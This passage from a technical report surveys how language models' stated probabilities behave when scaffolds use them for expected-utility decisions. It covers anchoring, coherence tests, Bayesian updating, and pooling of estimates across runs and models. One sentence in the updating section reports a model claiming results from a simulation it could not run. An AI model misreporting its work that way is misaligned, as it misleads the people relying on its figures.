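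With the dictionary, the decision can also depend on whether the question asks about failure or success. Suppose the precaution costs 25, which puts the threshold at 25%. If the model says the pump is "unlikely" to fail, the code converts that to a 20% risk, and the scaffold doesn't buy the precaution. If the model is asked whether the pump will keep working and answers "likely", the code converts that to 70%, which leaves a 30% risk, and the scaffold buys it. The two answers seem to express the same judgment, but they lead to different decisions because their assigned probabilities add up to 90% instead of 100%.

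No phrase lies between 25% and 50%, so a scaffold with a threshold of 30% will act just as if it were 45%.

These numbers describe how people interpret the phrases, which may differ from how a model uses them. For example, the models that Petridis and colleagues tested put "possible" higher than people do, so code that used the human number would understate the risk. Asking each model for its own numbers would avoid this mismatch, although a model may not use a phrase in a forecast to match the number it gives when asked. In tests by Xia and colleagues, confidence scores from phrase prompts correlated less with scores from other prompts than scores from different numeric scales or keywords did, which is a reason to ask for numbers when the threshold is known.

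### Numbers elsewhere in the prompt

Anchoring occurs when a number in the prompt shifts the model's stated number toward it. Psychologists have studied the same effect in people since the 1970s. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw the number 65 gave higher estimates of African countries' share of United Nations membership than people who saw 10.

A model that changes its estimate in response to a new number is making a mistake only if the number is irrelevant. Suppose a model estimates a 6% chance that a pump will fail because 3 of 50 similar pumps failed, and the prompt then adds that 10 of another 50 failed. The combined rate is 13 in 100, so the estimate should rise to 13%. If the prompt instead adds that the pump is in room 20, the estimate shouldn't change.

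Some anchors lie between these cases. If someone asks whether the risk is higher or lower than 20%, the question contains no data about pumps. But people usually ask about plausible values, so a model trained on human conversation has some reason to treat 20% as a hint. Experiments that use such questions may therefore measure a mixture of bias and sensible inference.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested comparison questions and irrelevant numbers separately. In 60 questions, the model first had to judge whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then to estimate it. The researchers ran each question many times with a high figure and many times with a low one. They calculated

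anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the median, and 1 means the median moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

In another 40 questions, they put an unrelated statement first, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asked for a quantity, such as the weight of a pelican. Here they counted a question as anchored if adding the statement changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

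| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The better models mostly ignored the slot machine, but comparison questions still affected about a third of their estimates. This fits the idea that the models partly treat a plausible figure as evidence. The effect can still be harmful, because the person who writes the prompt may have chosen the figure carelessly.

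GPT-4o's average index for comparison questions was 0.34. If probabilities behave like these quantities, asking whether a pump's risk is above or below 30%, rather than 5%, would raise the stated probability by about 8.5 percentage points, which could easily put a safe pump over the threshold.

It is uncertain whether probabilities behave this way, because most anchoring experiments measure something other than probabilities. Huang and colleagues asked for quantities. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions from a study of human anchoring, with hints that were facts, expert opinions or irrelevant numbers. In one example, the hints are a stock's highest and lowest prices from the previous Tuesday, which are real evidence about its price.

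*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) came closer by restricting the answers to percentages from 0% to 100%. It averaged all the possible answers, weighted by their token probabilities, as Σ i × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the normalized probability of the answer i%. This average can reveal a shift even when the written answer stays the same. Suppose that after a low anchor, a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "50%" and 0.4 to "40%". If the 0.4 moves to "65%" after a high anchor, the most likely answer is still "50%", but the average rises from 46% to 56%.

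In the six small, older models that Valencia-Clavijo tested, average answers mostly rose with the anchor, though by very different amounts. The prompt said that a roulette wheel had landed on the anchor number and then asked for a comparison with it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the roulette result from the effect of the comparison. The questions also asked about percentages of countries in the United Nations, which are facts to recall rather than probabilities of events.

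Two further projects are more directly relevant to the gap. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, as separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones in different parts of the prompt. The paper's own experiments partly use a probability scale. One of them distinguishes between a value pre-filled as a default, a label marking a value as the status quo, and a hint that someone endorses the value. Scaffold developers can easily pre-fill a default by accident, for example by showing the model a sample reply that contains "probability: 0.5".

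### Do stronger models resist anchors?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, since the two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites Takenami and colleagues, who also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But it also cites Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even with step-by-step reasoning or an instruction to ignore the hint.

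Huang and colleagues found only a small advantage for reasoning models. GPT-4o, which answered without a reasoning phase, was anchored on 27.3% of the questions, compared with 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22.0% for Qwen3. With about 100 questions, these gaps amount to only a few questions. DeepSeek-R1 was also slightly more affected by irrelevant numbers than GPT-4o. Because the models differ in many ways besides reasoning, the comparison can't show what caused the gaps.

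Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied how much the same model reasoned. The prompts came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In these prompts, a model estimates a quantity in a management scenario, either directly or after comparing it with a given number, and chooses its answer from an 11-point percentage scale.

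The anchor moved all seven models' answers toward it, by an average of 0.163 of the scale. If the scale runs from 0% to 100%, that is about 16 percentage points, enough to raise a stated risk from 6% to 22%. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

The amount of reasoning varied less than the token limits did. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average at that setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, so the setting changed their reasoning only slightly. The experiment had five anchoring scenarios, too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning. In fact, the reasoning version of Qwen3 had the weakest anchoring (0.11), and Claude without reasoning had the strongest (0.20).

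Reasoning may therefore help a little, but the evidence clearly shows that it does not remove the problem. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test that on the prompts the scaffold uses.

### Repairs by prompt

The obvious repair is to tell the model to be careful. Huang and colleagues tried this and several other prompts on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of questions that were anchored:

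| Added to the prompt | Llama, comparison | Llama, irrelevant | Qwen2.5, comparison | Qwen2.5, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| An instruction to set a standard before answering | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

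Advice to think carefully didn't help either model. Telling the model to set a standard first, by working out how it should judge the question, halved Llama's anchoring by comparisons. But all four additions made both models more susceptible to irrelevant numbers. Some of these increases are only one or two questions out of 40, so we can safely conclude only that none of the additions reduced this kind of anchoring. A prompt that reduces one kind of anchoring may not reduce the other.

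Kraishan tested a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but by an average of only 1.5 points (0.015 of the scale), and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even if the effect is real, it removes less than a tenth of the 16-point shift.

That instruction seems to conflict with another of Huang and colleagues' findings: the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where it had little effect. But a number that influences an answer is also more likely to come up in the reasoning, so the mentions could be a result of anchoring rather than a cause. The finding therefore may not be a reason to keep the model from discussing the number.

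A scaffold can deal with irrelevant numbers more simply by leaving them out. It can request the probability in a separate prompt that contains only the evidence about the event, without the budget, the other options' scores or a numerical example reply. The prompt can also omit the payoffs, since the code does the multiplication. This also guards against models that shift their probabilities when the payoffs change. Informative numbers have to stay in, so the developer still has to check whether the model gives them the right weight.

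Correcting models' answers for known human biases is riskier. Kraishan also tested framing, by describing the same options as gains or as losses. The models' choices shifted by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people's. A developer who had subtracted the usual human effect would have made the error larger, though the experiment measured choices rather than probabilities.

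## Tests of whether stated probabilities fit together

An expected-utility sum uses the probabilities of several states, so those probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a pump can work normally, leak or burst, and a scaffold prompts a model separately about each state. The model outputs 50%, 40% and 30%. Any one of these could be correct, but they can't all be, because exactly one of the states must occur and the probabilities add up to 120%.

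Only a burst causes a loss, which is 100, and a safety valve that costs 20 would prevent it. The scaffold should therefore buy the valve if the probability of a burst is above 20%. If the programmer normalizes the answers, that probability is 30/120 = 25% and the scaffold buys the valve. If the programmer instead keeps the first two answers and assigns the remainder to a burst, the probability is 10% and the scaffold doesn't buy it.

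Using the stated probabilities unadjusted also causes a problem, because they sum to 1.2. Going without the valve has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−100) = −30, which is worse than the −20 for buying it, so the scaffold buys it. Adding 100 to every utility shouldn't affect the choice, because utility has no natural zero. But going without the valve then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 90. If the code treats buying the valve as a certain result, it values that option at only 80, so the scaffold no longer buys it.

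Researchers call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. No probability may be negative, an event that is certain must have probability 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. Like the experiments on wording, coherence tests can expose an error before anyone knows the outcome.

### The betting argument

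The classic argument for coherence treats a probability as a fair price. Someone who gives an event a 40% probability should be willing to pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. At the model's prices, tickets on all three states of the pump cost $1.20, and exactly one of them pays $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the axioms of probability.

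The size of the loss also measures how incoherent the probabilities are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) restates a known result that the loss from the worst Dutch book corresponds to the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. Here, lowering each probability by 6.7 points would make them coherent, and the buyer loses 6.7 cents per ticket.

An agent that never bets can't lose money this way. For such an agent, the argument shows only that its stated probabilities can't all be fair prices at once, not that any single decision will turn out badly. Incoherence also doesn't prove that a model is misreporting its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that a decision-maker can truly hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. But a scaffold that makes several decisions from the same probabilities comes close to betting.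 It would pay up to 50, 40 and 30 for three insurance policies that each pay 100 in a different state, so it could spend 120 for a guaranteed 100.

The argument for coherence can also rest on accuracy, without any bets. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Lowering each of the three probabilities by 6.7 points reduces the sum of their squared errors by 0.013, whichever state occurs. Normalizing them does not guarantee an improvement. If the pump works normally, normalization raises the sum from 0.500 to 0.514.

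### Complements and sums

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The models' errors followed a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. Expressions with as many plus terms as minus terms, like the first one here, come out near zero, and those with extra plus terms come out too high. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

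One explanation is a pull toward 50%. In a model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models, the average stated probability is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where θ is the underlying probability, N is the number of cases that the judge samples mentally, and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The added 0.1s cancel in the first expression but leave 0.1 in the second.

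A pull of this size would turn a pump's 6% risk into 14.8%, enough to trigger a needless precaution in the original example. The probabilities of failure and no failure would still add up to 1, so the most obvious coherence test would not detect the error. If the outcomes were divided into three exclusive states instead, their probabilities would add up to 1.1.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports both kinds of test on Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text. The tests used 160 cases, each with three possible labels. In 100 cases, Jev had to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The other 60 were medical research questions. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not. They put the same questions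 to the language model Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off.

| Source of the probability | Average gap between the pair's sum and 1 | Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, token probability of "yes" | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Qwen's stated probabilities were usually close to coherent, but some were far off. The average gap was 0.122, and only 11.9% of pairs had a gap above 0.1, so those pairs must have been off by at least 28 percentage points on average. A user making a single decision would probably see no problem but would run some risk of a severe one.

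Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. A pull toward 50% can explain only part of this, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation also added up to about 1.05. Random variation between repeated requests was about a fifth of the size of the gaps between Jev's totals and 1, so repeating the questions wouldn't remove those gaps.

Current reasoning models do better on these simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for the probabilities of mutually exclusive states, each in a separate call. For every model, the median gap between the sum of these probabilities and 1 was at most 0.02.

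### Conjunctions and hidden causes

The probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this with two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Once a model has the director's name, only the second step remains, so its confidence should be at least as high as it was for the whole question.

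Their main model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, broke this rule on 31% of the questions when they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Some of these violations could be due to chance, since an agreement rate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points with 16 samples. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, it broke the rule on only 4.9% of the questions, mainly because its stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%. A model that states 100% for everything passes the test automatically, because the product of two 100% probabilities is also 100%.

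Matta and colleagues did expose the problem with another test, which used factual questions. They collected the different answers that the model gave to the same question and asked how confident it was in each. The confidences should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 5.06 on average, because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers. A scaffold that gets its probabilities by asking "how sure are you?" about one candidate at a time could have the same problem.

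Potash's main test uses a rule that scaffolds rely on whenever they break a question into cases, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one type of item, a pump has exactly one of three faults: a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake. The prompt describes an inspection, and the model estimates, in separate calls, the probability that the pump fails within 30 days, the probability of each fault, and the probability of failure given each fault. If the model gives the faults probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the matching failure probabilities are 10%, 20% and 40%, its direct estimate of the probability of failure should be 5 + 6 + 8 = 19%.

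GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other five models' average gaps were equivalent to about 4 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%. The gaps were largest when an event required several linked claims to be true and the prompt described the evidence in words. Claude Haiku 5.5's gaps on those items were equivalent to about 19 points near 50%, although it did well on the pump items.

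Some of the gaps came from unstable answers and would shrink if the scaffold asked again. Potash repeated part of the test in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while part of Gemini's inconsistency remained in every wording. This difference is tentative because the error ranges overlap.

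Potash also tested whether models distinguish between seeing an action and taking it, which matters because expected utility depends on what the action would cause. For example, if technicians mostly use slow charging on newer batteries, slow-charged batteries will last longer partly because they are newer. The models almost always corrected for this kind of confounding, though there were only five such items. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the uncorrected rate once and were off by about 7 and 10 points, respectively.

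### Updating on evidence

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should change a probability by a specific amount. If one explanation makes the evidence four times as likely as another does, the odds favoring the first over the second should quadruple. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares this expected change with the actual change in a model's token probabilities. For example, it measures how a stated preference for "social observers" changes the odds that the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare.

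The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes in log-odds across 6,460 comparisons. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. But the slope, which shows whether the changes are big enough, was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in the paper's table, where Bayes' rule requires 1.

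If a pump has a 6% risk of failure, a warning sign that is four times as likely before a failure as otherwise should raise the risk to 20%. With slopes of 0.30 and 0.48, the risk would rise to only about 9% and 11%, the first below the 10% threshold and the second above it. However, the slopes came from token probabilities in models without instruction tuning. The token probability of the evidence also depends on its exact wording, which could exaggerate the expected change.

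Filbry and colleagues tested stated probabilities in an invented world of proteins, where a model gets the starting probabilities, the exact statistics and some test results. In one case, the correct answer was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but got both numbers right when it reasoned first. In a harder case that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had no means of running, and gave 85% for a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With access to a Python interpreter, it wrote a real simulation and answered 27%.

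Exact statistics aren't available for pumps, so the scaffold usually has to ask the model how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares models' updated probabilities with those that follow from their own starting probabilities and likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues made a similar comparison in games of Twenty Questions, where models without reasoning soon diverged from the answers their own estimates implied. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

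### One conversation or several

A scaffold can ask for related probabilities in separate conversations or in one. Filbry and colleagues compared the two using 30 scenarios based on questions from ForecastBench. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten paired two phrasings of the same event, and ten used a series of six thresholds, such as the share of a region that an army controls, where a higher threshold can't be more likely than a lower one. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate conversations:

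| Question | Linked question | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date: 35% | It does not: 88% | They add up to 123% |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% | The second event implies the first |
| A conflict kills at least 1,000 people: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | They are the same event |

When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered the questions in one conversation and could see their earlier answers, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% and Gemma 4 31B's fell to one scenario in 30. The older Qwen 2.5 32B also improved.

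The rates for separate conversations overstate the practical problem. The researchers counted any deviation, even of one point, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A series of six thresholds allows 15 comparisons, so small random differences could easily put one pair in the wrong order. One pair of supposedly equivalent phrasings differed in meaning, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave 70% to blocking the rule and 60% to striking it down, which is coherent. But random variation of a few points can't explain probabilities that total 123%.

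This result seems to conflict with Potash's experiment, in which the best models were nearly coherent across separate calls. The difference may be that Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, so a model could work out the same answer each time. For an open forecast, it has to decide which considerations matter in each call. The two experiments also used different models, and neither shows how the newest ones handle open forecasts in separate conversations.

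A scaffold should therefore ask for the probabilities of all the states in one prompt, tell the model that exactly one state will occur, and use code to check that the probabilities sum to 1. It should store them for later use instead of asking again. Filbry and colleagues likewise recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs across conversations.

The drawback is that answers in one conversation are not independent. After stating 35% for a blockade, a model can produce the second answer by subtracting from 100%, which adds no information about China, so averaging the two implied risks would not reduce the error. In separate conversations, the 88% for no blockade implies a 12% risk, and the user can see from the conflict with 35% that at least one answer is badly wrong. If the errors in the two answers were independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 35% and 12%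 would also reduce the standard deviation of the error to about 7 points.

The order of the questions can matter too, since an early answer puts a number in the prompt that could anchor later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one context. Its average token probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling, although it had received no new evidence.

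A scaffold can make a decision in one conversation and check the probabilities in separate ones. In Potash's test, direct answers with a large gap from the sum over cases had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a small gap, so a large gap is a good reason to involve a person. Checking a three-state question takes seven calls, which would cost between a fraction of a cent and about 31 cents at Potash's prices. The gap doesn't show which answer to keep. When it was large, the sum over cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

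### Repairs

Normalization makes the probabilities of any list of exclusive states add up to 1, but whether it improves them depends on where the error was. In the valve example, if the model overstated all three probabilities by a fifth, normalizing recovers the correct 25% for the burst. If only the burst probability was too high, normalizing lowers the two correct probabilities and leaves the burst at 25% instead of 10%.

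Normalizing also does little to correct a pull toward 50%. Suppose the true probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, and the model states 0.8θ + 0.1 when the true probability is θ. It then states 82%, 16.4% and 11.6%, which normalize to 74.5%, 14.9% and 10.5%. The probability of the rarest state is still about five times its true value. Potash found that normalizing the probabilities of the cases reduced the average gaps by at most a quarter, because those probabilities already added up to nearly 1 and the inconsistency lay elsewhere.

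Normalization can help more when a model tends to assign too high a probability to any claim it is shown. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* has the model generate alternatives to its answer, rate each one independently, and divide its original confidence by the sum of all the ratings, including the original. If it gives its answer 90% and two incompatible alternatives 60% and 30%, the corrected confidence is 50%. The alternatives must be incompatible, and leaving out a plausible one makes the result too high.

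Developers can also train models for coherence. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou present their tests as a benchmark, CoherenceBench. They also train a model by penalizing the Dutch books that its answers allow, and report that this improves coherence more than training on the Brier score does, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* predicts that training against inconsistencies among a few questions will carry over to new questions of the same pattern, but not to inconsistencies that appear only among larger groups of questions.

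Another option is to train a model on the behavior of an ideal reasoner. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights after seeing a traveler's earlier choices. The version trained on a Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one trained on the travelers' choices. Guessing would agree 33% of the time. These figures cover one narrow task and measure recommended flights rather than stated probabilities.

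A model can avoid a penalty for incoherence without being accurate. For example, it could pass every test on an event and its negation by answering 50% to both. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan warn that models can satisfy negation checks by refusing to commit.

Specific numbers can also be coherent but wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. For the pump in the original example, a model might state a 10% chance of a leak, 5% of a burst, 15% of either, and 85% of neither. These numbers pass every test of sums, complements and conjunctions, and no bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against them. If the true probability of failure is 6%, the scaffold still buys the precaution and loses 4.

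## Averaging and recalibrating several estimates

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent and still be consistently too high. They also vary randomly, since a model often states a different number when asked again. Pooling combines several estimates of one event into a single estimate, which reduces the random variation. Recalibration corrects stated probabilities with a function fitted to past outcomes and is meant to reduce the consistent error. Both are calculations on the stated probabilities, so a scaffold can apply them without access to the model's internals.

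### What averaging removes

Suppose a scaffold asks about the same pump n times and averages the answers. Each answer varies around the model's typical answer with a standard deviation of s, and any two answers have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The variance shrinks toward zero as n grows if the answers are independent (r = 0), but it never falls below half of s² if r is 0.5.

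Averaging several answers reduces the variance around the model's typical answer, which may itself be far from the truth. Suppose a pump's true risk is 6%, and a model's answers are roughly normally distributed around 8% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A single answer exceeds the 10% threshold about 31% of the time, and the scaffold then buys a precaution the owner doesn't need. The mean of 20 independent answers exceeds the threshold only about 1% of the time.

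If the answers scatter around 12% instead, a single answer leads to the wrong choice 69% of the time and the mean of 20 answers does so 99% of the time. Averaging raises expected regret from 2.8 to 3.9, because it removes the low answers that would have led to the right choice by luck.

### Fresh reasoning or repeated answers

How strongly the answers correlate depends on how much of the work the model redoes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

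For 30 cases of each kind, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning per case, with no instruction to settle on a number. The researchers then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 probabilities per case. About half of the variation among these came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. That share is r in the formula for answers that follow the same piece of reasoning. Answers that follow separate pieces vary independently around the case's average, so their r is 0.

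| Answers the scaffold averages | Share of a single answer's variance that remains |
|---|---|
| 20 answers after one piece of reasoning | 52.5% |
| 2 answers, each after fresh reasoning | 50% |
| 4 answers after each of 5 pieces of reasoning | 12.5% |
| 20 answers, each after fresh reasoning | 5% |

Two complete runs therefore do slightly better than 20 answers sampled from the end of one. Sampling only the end also makes the model look steadier than it is, because the 20 answers have only half the variance of fresh runs. That share will differ for other models, and these two models are well behind current ones. Even fresh runs share the same training and prompt, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

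### Mean, median and log-odds

Suppose five fresh runs give the pump a risk of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 40%. The scaffold can take the mean or the median, or drop the highest and lowest answers and take the mean of the rest (a trimmed mean). It can also average the log-odds, where

log-odds of p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and then convert the average x back with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Choice at a 10% threshold |
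|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | buys |
| Median | 6% | holds |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | holds |
| Mean of the log-odds (−2.53) | 7.4% | holds |

The best rule here depends on why one run answered 40%. The median would discard the most useful answer if that run noticed a crack the others overlooked, but with the mean, one mistake would determine the purchase decision if the run had misread a date. The formulas can't distinguish these cases, so a wide spread is a reason to read the runs' reasoning. Log-odds pooling also fails if any run states exactly 0%, because the log-odds are then negative infinity.

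The choice of rule for combining estimates has made little difference over many questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, compares the rules on questions from ForecastBench. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. Combining ten runs gave 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. On a larger set of 1,610 questions, the score improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen.

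These scores also show that little of the error comes from random variation between runs. The mean of ten independent runs has a tenth of a single run's variance, so the improvement of 0.0042 should be nine tenths of that variance. A single run's variance is therefore about 0.0047 (a standard deviation of 7 points), and averaging infinitely many runs would only lower the score to about 0.1135. The remaining error comes from the average answer being wrong and from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

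### Combining different models

Different models should share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model. Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that an aggregate of 12 models matched a tournament of about 900 human forecasters. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, cite this result and ask which models to combine when the budget allows only five forecasts per question.

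The squared error of a mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. For the five answers about the pump, the variance is 0.02. If the pump survives, the average squared error is 0.0344 and the squared error of the mean is 0.0144. If it fails, they are 0.7944 and 0.7744. Averaging reduces the error by the same amount in both cases, and the reduction is larger when the estimates disagree more, as long as they are equally accurate.

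Aitchison and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models, one of which had extra training in forecasting. They tried all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

They then excluded each model in turn and measured how much lower the best team drawn from the remaining models scored, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini alone lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

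The gains are probably smaller than they look, because picking the best of 101 teams tends to overstate how good that team is (the optimizer's curse). The paper gives no confidence intervals. It also limits every pooled probability to between 5% and 95%. A pump with a 1% risk would be given a probability of 5%, so a scaffold that protects any pump with a risk above 3% would protect every pump.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. With three such models, the variance formula puts the variance of their mean error at 0.77 + 0.23/3 = 0.85 times that of a single model, so their mean is as good as that of about 1.2 independent models. The paper gives 1.3, which is the limit as more models with that correlation are added. If the errors are differences from the 0-or-1 outcome, though, some of the correlation comes from the unpredictability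 of the outcomes themselves. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads will have the same 50-point error on every toss.

Adding a less accurate model to an average can help if its errors differ from those of the other models. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging it with an equally accurate model reduces this to 4.9 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it instead with a worse model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 7 points but are uncorrelated with the first model's, reduces it to 4.3. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research on ensembles.

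*AIA Forecaster* combines its system's forecasts with market prices. On heavily traded questions, the system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111. A weighted mean that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On an easier set, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and the best-fitting mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone.

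Another option is to fit the pooling rule to resolved questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a study by Douven in which rules fitted to the forecasts of 15 models beat both the best single model and the standard pooling formulas, partly because the rules used disagreements between the models as information.

Simple averaging can also do worse than the best single model. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models ranked business ventures by their prospects, and every ensemble tested did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But the researchers could identify the best model only after seeing the outcomes. An ensemble gives a user who has to choose beforehand some protection against picking a bad model. The result also concerns rankings, so it may not apply to probabilities.

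### Several estimates in one answer

Repeated runs cost money, so a developer might ask for several estimates in one call. An-Sheng Jhang tests this in the preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It has not been peer reviewed, and only some of its experiments were preregistered. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that a keen hiker drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. The five estimates are far from independent, like other answers given in one conversation.

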